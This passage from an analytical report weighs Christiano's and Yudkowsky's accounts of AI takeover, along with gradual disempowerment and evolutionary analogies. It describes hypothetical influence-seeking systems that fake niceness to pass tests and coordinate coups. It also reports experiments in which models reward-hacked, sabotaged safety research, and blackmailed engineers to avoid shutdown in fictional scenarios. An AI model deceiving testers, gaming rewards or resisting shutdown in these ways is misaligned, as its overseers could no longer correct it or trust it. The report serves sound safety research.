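The AIs in this story don't need a hidden goal, unlike Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Training has worked in the sense that the systems still try to make things look good to human judges, but the result is a violent takeover anyway. The story was not Christiano's main forecast, since he assumed that alignment would be harder, and that society would handle AI more competently, than he expects. He thought things would probably be messier, with AI systems committing fraud and theft so widely that the means of correcting them break down much earlier.

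The story also depends on rapid change. Christiano centred it on a world that goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years. That felt a bit fast to him, and he thought a much slower change would give people time to solve the problem. The story's biggest gap is that it leaves out alignment research, though he expected a huge amount of it during those years, much of it with the help of powerful AI. If that research succeeded, people would not have to rely on adding more sensors.

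### Why training might keep influence-seekers

An influence-seeking system behaves well only as long as that is the best way to gain influence. Christiano argues that training could produce such systems through selection. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps the ones that score well. Once it reaches policies that understand the world in detail, some of them may seek influence. Such a policy can work out that developers keep and deploy systems that score well, so it tries to score well. Selecting for high scores would then not remove it.

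This argument applies only to systems that understand their situation. One commenter gave the example of an AI trained on a boat-racing game that collected power-ups instead of finishing the race. If it had understood that people were judging it, it might have raced properly so that they would leave the game running, and collected power-ups later. It didn't understand this, so its mistake was easy to see.

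Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But because gradient descent works in small steps, a system might learn roughly the right goal while it is still too simple to gain anything from a long-term plan. Christiano found this only partly reassuring. If the system's idea of the goal were still imperfect when it became more sophisticated, a little more influence-seeking might raise its score as much as a slightly better idea of the goal. He thought it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers made a great effort to prevent it.

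Developers could test systems for niceness and give more responsibility to the ones that pass, but then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. A poor test can make things worse. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate systems are influence-seekers. The other 90 mean well but pass each test only 80% of the time, because they sometimes tell the testers unwelcome things. The influence-seekers study the testers and pass 99% of the time. After five rounds, about 29 well-meaning systems and 10 influence-seekers remain, so the influence-seekers' share has grown from 10% to about 24%.

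A good test would reduce the share of influence-seekers, but the testers would have to know something that the influence-seekers couldn't work out or fake. Christiano thinks people would lose that advantage as AI became more sophisticated than they are. AI systems would then have to do the testing, and some of them might be influence-seekers too.

Punishing bad behaviour runs into a similar problem. Suppose an AI that manages deliveries falsifies its delivery times, and its developers find out and mark this as bad. The AI might learn to concentrate on delivering on time, or it might learn that if it falsifies records, it must make sure nobody can ever mark this as bad. Both lessons fit the correction, and Christiano said in his talk that it was very unclear which one gradient descent would teach. Experiments may help to settle that.

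In this example, the AI cares about the score itself. Christiano told Filan that a system might instead want something arbitrary, such as a world full of paperclips, and do well in training so that developers would build more systems like it. He considered this far more speculative, but more "brutally catastrophic" if it happened.

### From useful service to correlated failure

At first, influence-seekers would gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They might make money for their owners, give sensible advice on policy or help people feel happy. Occasionally one would fail badly. An automated company might take the money and disappear, or a police system might start seizing resources to stop officials from shutting it down.

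In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expected people to understand the general danger but to have trouble judging how large it was. Depending less on AI would be expensive, so they might not act until they had seen a clear warning shot. He added that if people were good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one. In the talk, he was more hopeful about laboratory evidence, saying that if these dangers are real, researchers have a very good chance of producing fairly compelling demonstrations of them. He was less sure that people would act on such evidence. For example, he doubted that developers would give up language models if one threatened to kill a user's family.

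Christiano expects people to rely on AI for more and more until they could not recover from what he calls a correlated automation failure. Many automated systems would fail or defect at about the same time, and each failure would make others more likely. He expects this to happen during a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down part of a country's power grid. The AI systems that manage hospitals, banks and food supplies face conditions unlike any in their training, and some of them fail by accident. These failures worsen the disruption, which causes more systems to fail and frightened people to make mistakes. Influence-seekers can now gain more by seizing what they can than by staying useful. People could rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would face powerful influence-seekers that they probably couldn't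 remove.

Christiano compares the loss of control to a human revolt or coup. An AI that rebels alone will normally lose, because other systems will oppose it or alert people, so rebellion makes sense only if enough others join in. Suppose a successful takeover needs 60% of the most capable systems. If they all expect only 5% to rebel, they will all stay loyal, but the same systems with the same goals will attack if they all expect 80% to rebel. A war could raise their expectations in this way, because it makes problems harder for people to detect and correct. The situation also becomes less stable as AI gains power. If a takeover needs only 10% of the systems, a few early defections might convince the rest.

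Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned this in the comments on the 2019 essay. He pointed out that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they might police one another. He wrote that the world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered with the example of China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without an especially strong way to coordinate. He thought most leaders today don't attempt coups because they would gain little, whereas influence-seeking AI might expect to gain a lot of what humans own. Ngo still thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. If he is right, correlated failure is more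 likely if a few systems hold most of the power.

People could also lose control without any obvious disaster. As armies, police forces and bureaucracies become more automated, their leaders depend on machinery they don't understand. A general might give an order and find that nothing happens. The government might panic and try to regain control, but its response would depend on the same kind of systems and might fail too. Christiano told Filan that his default picture was of a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold accountable.

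Christiano doesn't claim to know which of these endings is most likely. He wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, and in the talk he put outcomes of this general kind at "tens of percent". In the 2019 essay, he assumes that AI spreads widely through society before disaster strikes. A fast enough takeoff would prevent this, but he thought much the same basic problems would then occur inside an AI laboratory. His account would then be close to Yudkowsky's story of a dangerous prototype.

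### Force, and the routes the story leaves out

Shulman complained that essays like *What failure looks like* lead readers to imagine a takeover without robot armies. A Vox article about the essay made this mistake, and also took "influence" to mean influence over people. Shulman pointed out that by the time of such a takeover, any effective army would consist of robots. AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military power that people couldn't overcome, even if they were united.

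Christiano agreed that the word "influence" had given people the wrong idea, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. He still expected failure before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because AI systems would have easier ways to win than a straightforward war. He worried that a story about armies would make unity look like a solution, when it would only buy time. It might also make the alignment problem look too easy. He thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, at least for a while, and that it was harder to notice when things had gone wrong in ways humans couldn't understand.

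In the same exchange, Christiano said that an actual robot takeover might follow about a year after people lost the ability to steer events. He admitted that Part I was misleading on this point, because it dwells on what might be a very short period. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, it's not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048. The "whimper", his name for the ending of Part I, could therefore be quite short and end in violence. Even his picture of a gradual drift assumes that people don't resist very hard, and he told Filan that serious resistance could lead to violent conflict.

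Dai worried instead that a vivid story about one danger might lead readers to think it was the only one. He listed several others. AI-powered propaganda could make everyone effectively insane. Groups of people could settle different parts of the universe and build terrible societies that they mistook for utopias. AI-run companies could merge until one system controlled a whole country's economy, and that system could then turn on humanity.

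Christiano replied that he was describing only what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. He thought company mergers could make that failure worse, and he treated propaganda and false utopias as separate problems. This division is reasonable, but completely preventing both failures the essay describes would still leave some of Dai's dangers in place.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. Today people influence institutions on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Duvenaud, a co-author, said in an interview that "life can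 only get so bad when you're needed".

AI could remove that need. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, a share that has hardly changed in more than a century. If AI became better and cheaper than people at almost every job, companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that live largely on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

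They distinguish between two outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps even rich, but have little say over where the economy is going. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford to live. Attempts to prevent this might only move the problem from the economy to the state. If the state taxed AI and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the state more than ever, while the state would no longer depend on them.

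Much of this comes from Part I of Christiano's essay. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to lose control slowly while the statistics look good, and anyone who holds back to lose out to competitors. They cite Christiano on why people couldn't oversee so much AI labour. But they leave out the influence-seekers of Part II and the sudden failure at the end. They also rely less on faulty training. In Christiano's account, people lose control because AI systems pursue the wrong things. Kulveit and colleagues think each system could do what its operators asked while society drifted away from what people want. Solving intent alignment would therefore remove Christiano's problem, but not necessarily theirs. They cite his essay as an argument against sudden disempowerment, which fits Part I much better than Part II.

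Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, accepts some of this but doubts that it would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that people would still own capital after their wages disappeared. AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax the AI systems' earnings. A few people would also control the leading companies and governments. If their AI assistants were truthful, these people would know that they were about to lose power, and there would be few enough of them to coordinate. Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power among humans and a catastrophe from misaligned AI are each about ten times more likely than all humans losing control even though alignment is solved.

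This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control. But most people could still lose nearly all their influence to other people, which would not be an AI takeover. Davidson's point about capital also depends on property rights lasting through a period of enormous change. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

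Davidson also asks whether AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, since millions of very capable systems would be working on alignment while people gradually lost influence. Reasonably well-aligned systems should help to align their successors even better, while others might sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be the more familiar one of AI seeking power. Shulman raised much the same doubt about Part I. Davidson thinks slight misalignment might still last if people came to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, and adopted beliefs that justify handing over more control. He finds this version more convincing than he had expected.

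Mowshowitz was more persuaded. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem, even in worlds that survive the faster dangers, and knows of no good solution. There may also be an intermediate stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how everyday use of chatbots can disempower people, expects humans to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents acting alone.

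In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the more basic criticism that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops all make the danger worse, he says, whereas real societies also produce movements, laws and conflicts that counteract it. People who expect AI to replace them may react long before it can, and their reaction could change how AI develops. The criticism applies less to Christiano, who expected popular movements and thought some states might actually slow AI development. He thought those states would fail because their rivals would overtake them, but this would be much less of a problem if the main rivals slowed down together.

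## Human evolution as a precedent for AI

Yudkowsky expects a sudden leap in what AI can do, which Christiano's account doesn't require. Yudkowsky's main evidence is humans, the only general intelligence to have appeared on Earth so far. He compares natural selection to gradient descent because both make many small changes and keep those that score better. He concludes from human evolution that a small change in design can bring an enormous gain in ability, and that a process can select very hard for one thing and still produce minds that want something else. These two lessons are independent, so AI could improve smoothly and still end up with the wrong goals.

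### Chimpanzees and the Moon

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly six million years ago. Their genomes are about 98.6% identical where they line up, according to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025). Yet humans have walked on the Moon, and chimpanzees have not built a spaceship that can go even a tenth of the way there. In a 2021 chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of the environmental impact.

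Natural selection never favored humans for building rockets. It adds genes slowly and only a few at a time, so Yudkowsky thinks it can't have added human abilities in chemistry, metallurgy and engineering one by one. He infers that some fairly compact change to an ape improves its performance at almost everything.

The percentage alone doesn't show how small the genetic change was. The 1.4% of DNA that differs between humans and chimpanzees is about 44 million letters, or about 22 million mutations in each lineage since the two split. Most mutations have no effect on survival, but nobody knows how many of the others shaped the mind. Human brains are also about three times the size of chimpanzee brains. To an AI developer, that part of the difference would look more like tripling computing power, which companies do routinely, than like a new idea.

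### What selection rewarded

Christiano (2018) answered in *Takeoff speeds* that chimpanzees are nearly useless because nothing selected them for being useful. Humans are still better at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve for, but by a much smaller margin. The abilities a process selects for can improve steadily while others change abruptly. Unlike natural selection, AI developers constantly test for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to rise more smoothly. If general reasoning is a great help, developers should find a crude version of it early, while their systems are still weak in other ways.

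*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this answer into two claims. One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. The other is that developers will keep selecting for whatever makes AI more capable. It isn't obvious that they will find every simple but powerful change. A commenter on the post replied that developers needn't be cleverer than evolution, as long as they judge systems by how useful they are. This is a good reply for changes that help immediately, but a weaker one for changes that help only once several other pieces are in place, because a test of usefulness would miss them until then.

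Christiano also put a limit on how strongly the human leap can support the view that intelligence naturally comes in jumps. Even if intelligence rises smoothly whenever someone selects for it directly, there is some probability, *q*, that evolution would neglect it for a long time and then produce it abruptly. Observing the leap can therefore multiply the odds of the jumps view by at most 1/*q*. Someone who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and sets *q* at 0.5 can't go higher than 33%. With *q* at 0.05, the same person could reach 83%. Yudkowsky thinks explanations like evolutionary neglect often aren't very probable in advance, particularly when people use them to excuse an awkward fact, but neither man offers a way to measure *q*.

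Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality, but he thought the human case still shows what designs are possible. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a small change that opened up a huge range of abilities, so developers could come across one too. They could also exploit it faster, because a project with a working AI can add a hundred times as many chips, while nobody can make a human brain a hundred times as large.

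The existence of humans shows that such designs are possible, but not whether developers will find one before shallower systems have transformed the economy. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about which will happen first.

### Why people use contraception

Inclusive fitness is, roughly, an individual's success in passing on copies of its genes, including the copies that its relatives carry. In MIRI's 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that natural selection optimised human ancestors for this and nothing else, yet people don't pursue it. They want things like good food and sex, which used to lead to surviving children. Soares points out that their ancestors couldn't have pursued fitness deliberately, because they couldn't reason about it. Humans eventually could, but they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving. People who learn about evolution are often keen to correct their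 beliefs, but they don't ask to stop enjoying meals and eat only when they calculate that it would help their genes.

People's goals also separated from reproduction late. Yudkowsky dates farming to about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise, and says that even farming didn't cause the separation immediately. Contraception arrived near the end, in a burst of technology far too quick for natural selection to respond to. By then people were also reflecting on themselves more and taking more of their values from culture. For nearly the whole period, anyone checking whether people still ate, mated and raised children would have seen reassuring results.

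One objection is that humans haven't failed by evolution's measure. A commenter on *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* noted that there are about 8 billion people and only 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees. Others answered that birth rates in industrialised countries are now too low to replace the population, and that people could have far more children than they do. The population figures are a good reason not to call the human case a complete failure, but Yudkowsky's claim is about what people aim for, not their reproductive success.

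The AI researcher Quintin Pope raises a more serious objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He denies that evolution trained humans in one environment and then released them into another. Brains learn throughout life from their own rewards and mistakes, and a person born today learns in today's world. In his view, someone who grew up on the savannah and someone who grew up in a modern city are products of two different training runs, so their different behaviour is little evidence of how one trained model would behave in a new situation.

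Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this is hardly comforting, because if what a mind ends up wanting depends so heavily on the details of its training, developers who keep training more capable systems with new data and methods should expect surprises too. Pope's distinction still matters, because contraception is poor evidence that a finished model will suddenly change its behaviour but better evidence that rewards which work in one training environment can have different results in another.

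### Breeding for friendliness

Christiano responds to the lesson about goals by arguing that natural selection is the wrong comparison. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he suggests animal breeding instead, because a breeder, like an AI developer, chooses what to select for. He thinks that if people had been bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would quite likely be so across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people carefully ran the breeding programme the whole time, he thinks it might not break down until people's abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

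One advantage breeders have over natural selection is that they can foresee an invention and prepare for it before it exists. For example, a breeder who wanted people to care about having descendants for its own sake could offer contraception to every generation and breed only from those who refused it.

Nobody has run Christiano's experiment on people, so dogs are the best available test. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* reports that, compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of those that do were bred for aggression. So selective breeding can produce animals that are friendly in a wide range of ordinary situations.

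But unlike dogs, people bred for friendliness would know they were being bred, so an unfriendly person could fake friendliness, much like the influence-seeking AI that Christiano worries about. His thought experiment therefore depends on the breeders being able to detect the pretence.

Breeding also changes traits that the breeder isn't watching. People who bred bulldogs and pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Even a loving dog may not want what is best for humans. The post on selective breeding describes a hypothetical superintelligent dog that replaces people with better owners, who would play with it more and love it more deeply than any human could. It might ignore the original humans, forcibly change them or kill them in the process. A breeder could try to correct such preferences as the dog became more intelligent, but would have to notice them first.

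In some ways gradient descent gives developers more control than breeders have, because developers don't have to wait for a useful mutation. It may matter more that human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection had no such concept to turn into a desire. A language model can already explain both genetic fitness and human welfare. Training might be able to connect its motives to a concept it already has, although a model could understand a concept without caring about it.

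Christiano says the breeding analogy suggests a "much more tentative conclusion" than Yudkowsky's. The analogy weakens the case for expecting failure early on, while AI has near-human abilities and developers can still check what they are getting, but it gives much less reason for confidence about superintelligence.

### Culture and the human leap

Pope also rejects the lesson about ability, because he thinks culture caused the human leap. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, because its genes pass on almost none of it, but humans can also pass on knowledge through culture. Pope estimates that a brain making two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes only one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in the culture, culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

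On this account, individual brains had been improving smoothly all along, and the sudden change came when their learning began to accumulate. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of millions of small ones that they delete. Pope points to an AI method that spent 10 to 40 times as much computing on an inner learning process as on the outer one, and to later research that got about the same results with almost none of the inner part. Reusing the work that went into earlier models would save relatively little, even though developers train each new model from scratch, because each uses far more computing than the last. He concludes that evolution shouldn't even serve as an illustration of how AI might suddenly improve.

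Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the history is wrong. In *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, he notes that animals had many ways to pass things on besides genes. Beavers leave dams to their young, and many animals learn by imitating their parents. In the monkey brain regions studied, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Kulveit takes this as a sign that imitation already had plenty of capacity before humans evolved.

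Pope's arithmetic has the same problem. If an animal passed on only a millionth of its learning, his method would give 1,200 cultural updates for every genetic one. Culture should then have overtaken evolution in many species, unless most of what they passed on was soon lost.

Another commenter on Kulveit's post suggests that this is what happened, and that knowledge began to build up only when people passed on enough to make up for what was lost with each death. As a simple model, suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and keeps a share *r* of everything its parents knew. The total eventually settles at 1/(1 − *r*). That is 2 units if *r* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99, although the last total would take hundreds of generations to reach. A modest improvement in memory or language could therefore have had very large effects, even if nothing else about the brain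 changed.

This model supports both Pope's idea that culture mattered and Yudkowsky's idea that small changes can have huge consequences. Kulveit thinks the missing ability may have been something like symbolic language, which people either have or don't, rather than a gradual increase in how much they could pass on. He also warns against working backwards from modern humans, because their unusual talent for learning from others may be a result of living with culture for some ten thousand generations rather than what started it.

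If the cause of the human leap is unknown, nobody can be sure that AI has already used up the same advantage. Kulveit gives the example of keeping what it learns, since GPT-4 would forget a new idea once the user opened a new chat. An AI that kept what it learned and shared it with other copies might improve abruptly, for much the same reason that Pope thinks humans did.

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very fast, either by doing AI research or by seeking out new training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study beforehand. Mowshowitz answers that AI systems improving the training of later systems would be very similar to people teaching their children, the process Pope thinks made humans powerful. Pope also says repeating evolution's sudden leap would take an inner learner with billions of times more optimisation behind it than the process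 that built it. Mowshowitz doesn't see why the ratio has to be that large, and thinks it would be enough for the inner learner to be better at the things that matter.

### The separate claims in the sharp left turn

Soares's sharp left turn combines several predictions about how an AI's abilities will outrun its alignment. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022) separate them in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*. They treat two of the predictions, that abilities will spread to different subjects at the same time and that they will do so abruptly, as unnecessary for the danger but likely to make it worse. Human evolution supports some of the predictions much better than others.

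| Claim | Evidence from human evolution |
|---|---|
| An AI's abilities will spread to many new subjects | Strong evidence that this is possible |
| They will spread to those subjects at the same time | Weak, since human skills grew over thousands of years |
| They will spread in one abrupt step | Depends on the timescale |
| Alignment methods that worked before will then fail | Some, from contraception, but evolution had no alignment methods |
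| People won't be able to intervene | Almost none, since natural selection can't foresee or plan |

Whether the human leap was abrupt depends on what one compares it with. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago but started farming only about 12,000 years ago, in the last 0.2% or so of the time since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. If a 100-day training run stood for that whole period, everything since the first farms would fit into its last five hours. But those 12,000 years also span about 600 human generations, and most people alive then would have noticed little change.

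In the 2021 chat, Christiano argued that human culture should have overtaken evolution when the two were about equally fast, not when culture was already much faster. He expects AI to overtake human researchers in the same way, at a point when its impact is doubling in about a year rather than in weeks. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Nobody can give a date, but that is a problem for anyone who forecasts AI progress from how quickly human intelligence rose.

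Krakovna and colleagues also suggest ways an AI might repeat the leap. It could start learning outside its training, for example by writing notes to itself, much as culture let people learn without waiting for their genes to change. Or it could lack one skill that holds it back in many subjects, and improve in all of them once it acquired that skill. Either could happen even if AI training differs from evolution in some respects, so developers can look for both directly.

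Evolution offers the least support for the prediction that people won't be able to intervene. Developers can notice a problem coming and pause while they look for a solution, whereas natural selection could do neither before humans invented contraception. Developers might still fail, but the reasons to expect that come from arguments about AI and companies.

### What one case can show

Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence is too strong. Mowshowitz asks what people would have concluded if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years and humans' main conscious goal had been to spread their genes. Most would have become more optimistic about AI. The actual history should therefore make them at least slightly more pessimistic, although the test doesn't show how much.

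Human evolution is a single case, which is enough to refute the claims that a small change in design never brings a great gain in ability and that selecting hard for a simple measure always produces a mind that pursues it. A single case is much less useful for estimating how often something will happen. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that an event will happen in the next trial after *s* occurrences in *n* trials, or two-thirds after one occurrence in one trial. Even that figure assumes that evolution and AI training are trials of the same kind, which Christiano and Pope dispute.

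The number of cases is also unclear. Yudkowsky counts one, because only humans became generally intelligent, and he criticises people who give more weight to examples without that feature. Kulveit notes that evolution kept brains mostly aligned with reproduction in every other species. Alignment failure therefore looks rare if all those species count, but if only humans count, it has happened every time in a sample of one.

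Yudkowsky therefore needs his other arguments, such as his claim that intelligence has a simple core and alignment doesn't, to get from a worrying precedent to near-certainty. Experiments on trained models can test parts of those arguments more directly, because researchers can repeat the experiments and change one thing at a time.

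## Experiments on whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn about it beforehand. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he points out that by 2022 they already had small working models of alignment failures, and standards for understanding neural networks that nobody could yet meet. He thinks the need to succeed the first time makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

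Yudkowsky doesn't quite hold the view Christiano attributes to him. In MIRI's 2022 list, he grants that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems that won't kill them, but he doubts that it will be enough. Researchers would have to foresee every dangerous problem, produce each one early in a system too weak to do much harm, and find solutions that still work in a strong system. He expects training against a toy version of a takeover to produce local patches that would almost certainly break inside a superintelligence.

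Nobody can test that last prediction safely, but researchers can run smaller tests by training a model in one setting and seeing how it behaves in another. Yudkowsky's expectation looks more plausible if good behaviour rarely survives even a modest change of setting, and Christiano's looks more plausible if researchers can learn how to make it carry over. Neither man published forecasts for the experiments below, so this report infers their predictions from their general arguments.

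### How bad behaviour spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

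The flawed code alone didn't cause the change. In a second version of the training data, users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and a model trained on that version stayed well behaved elsewhere. The first model seems to have learned to act like the sort of assistant that would slip a flaw into a stranger's program. Another model learned to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and its other misbehaviour also appeared only with that phrase. A tester who didn't know the phrase could have judged this model safe.

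Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he wouldn't have predicted the result, and that it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He thought many good traits, including writing secure code, were linked in the model, so training it to be bad in one way made it bad in others. This matters for his theory that nothing pulls a system's aims towards what people want, because if good traits are linked, training on some of them may bring others along. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo the damage.

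Christiano's account didn't predict the result either. The systems in his 2019 essay go wrong because they chase a score or want influence, and a chatbot gains neither by telling strangers that AI should enslave them. But he had also written that questions about how training generalises are subtle, that people mostly don't know the answers, and that they can learn a lot in advance. This cheap experiment is a good example of learning in advance, but few researchers foresaw its result. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising a list of possible results would be, and the real ones surprised them considerably. Yudkowsky's condition that researchers foresee every dangerous problem looks harder to meet if they missed this one.

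Betley and colleagues deliberately trained models on bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in training closer to what companies do. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model documents about such flaws. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that came from Anthropic's real training and that they knew could be exploited.

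As soon as the model learned to cheat, its scores got worse on every measure of misconduct in the study, although the researchers had rewarded it only for the coding tasks. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. The documents helped the model learn to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce the same result.

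The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, which rewards good answers in conversations. It began to behave well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent, when it carried out tasks with software tools. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during the coding tasks that cheating was acceptable there also worked better. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. As with the insecure code, the effect of training the model on an action depended on what the action meant in context.

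Both accounts predict that a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them dishonestly, and Christiano gives very similar examples of systems that pursue proxies. Neither account requires the cheating to spread to sabotage. Yudkowsky's list warns that a problem may recur after a first patch has suppressed it, and the safety training in conversations was such a patch. It failed without any increase in the model's intelligence, which makes it look even more fragile than his argument requires. Yet the researchers caught the failure and found better remedies in the same study, which is how Christiano expects research to go. The study can't show whether those remedies would work in a much more capable model, because the model's general ability stayed about the same throughout.

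### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic had already found that good behaviour in conversation did not always carry over to action in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed most of this to missing safety training, since nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. In one test, misconduct was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

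The models' reasoning also resembled that of Yudkowsky's coffee-fetching robot, which has a reason to resist shutdown because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. One model, told to serve American interests, reasoned that it had to prevent its shutdown because it could not serve them afterwards. It is hard to tell whether the model worked this out from its goal or copied it from stories in which AIs think this way.

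Kutasov and colleagues tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime in three fictional tests. The table gives the average rates. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
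| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with the same reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, even though all of those roughly 10,000 examples showed an AI turning down a temptation very like the ones in the tests. Showing the model what to do helped much less than showing it why. The advice conversations were less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, but they worked as well as the larger set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Their quality mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without the rewriting, misconduct was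 19%.

Training on test-like dilemmas also didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which put a model through a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better in those audits. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Still, it illustrates the serious danger that training on a test can remove the evidence of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

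In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that training used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, which are much less likely to undo the benefits than training that rewards cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat.

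Yudkowsky's idea of local patches fits the test-like training well, but the advice result fits his view less well. Training the model to discuss other people's dilemmas changed what it did when it had tools and, in the story, its own survival was at stake. He could answer that the step from a conversation to a fictional office is tiny compared with the step to a superintelligence that really could kill its makers. That is a fair answer, but it means he can't use these experiments as evidence for his view. Christiano expected researchers to find out by trial and error which methods carry over, and here they did. Of the experiments described so far, this one best distinguishes between the two accounts, and it favours Christiano, at least for models of roughly today's ability.

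Yudkowsky and Christiano both worry that training instils knowledge more reliably than niceness, and one detail of the study supports that worry. After learning the constitution, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves thought. The difference remained even in Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what character its developers want without fully taking it on.

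### Larger models and a less cheerful verdict

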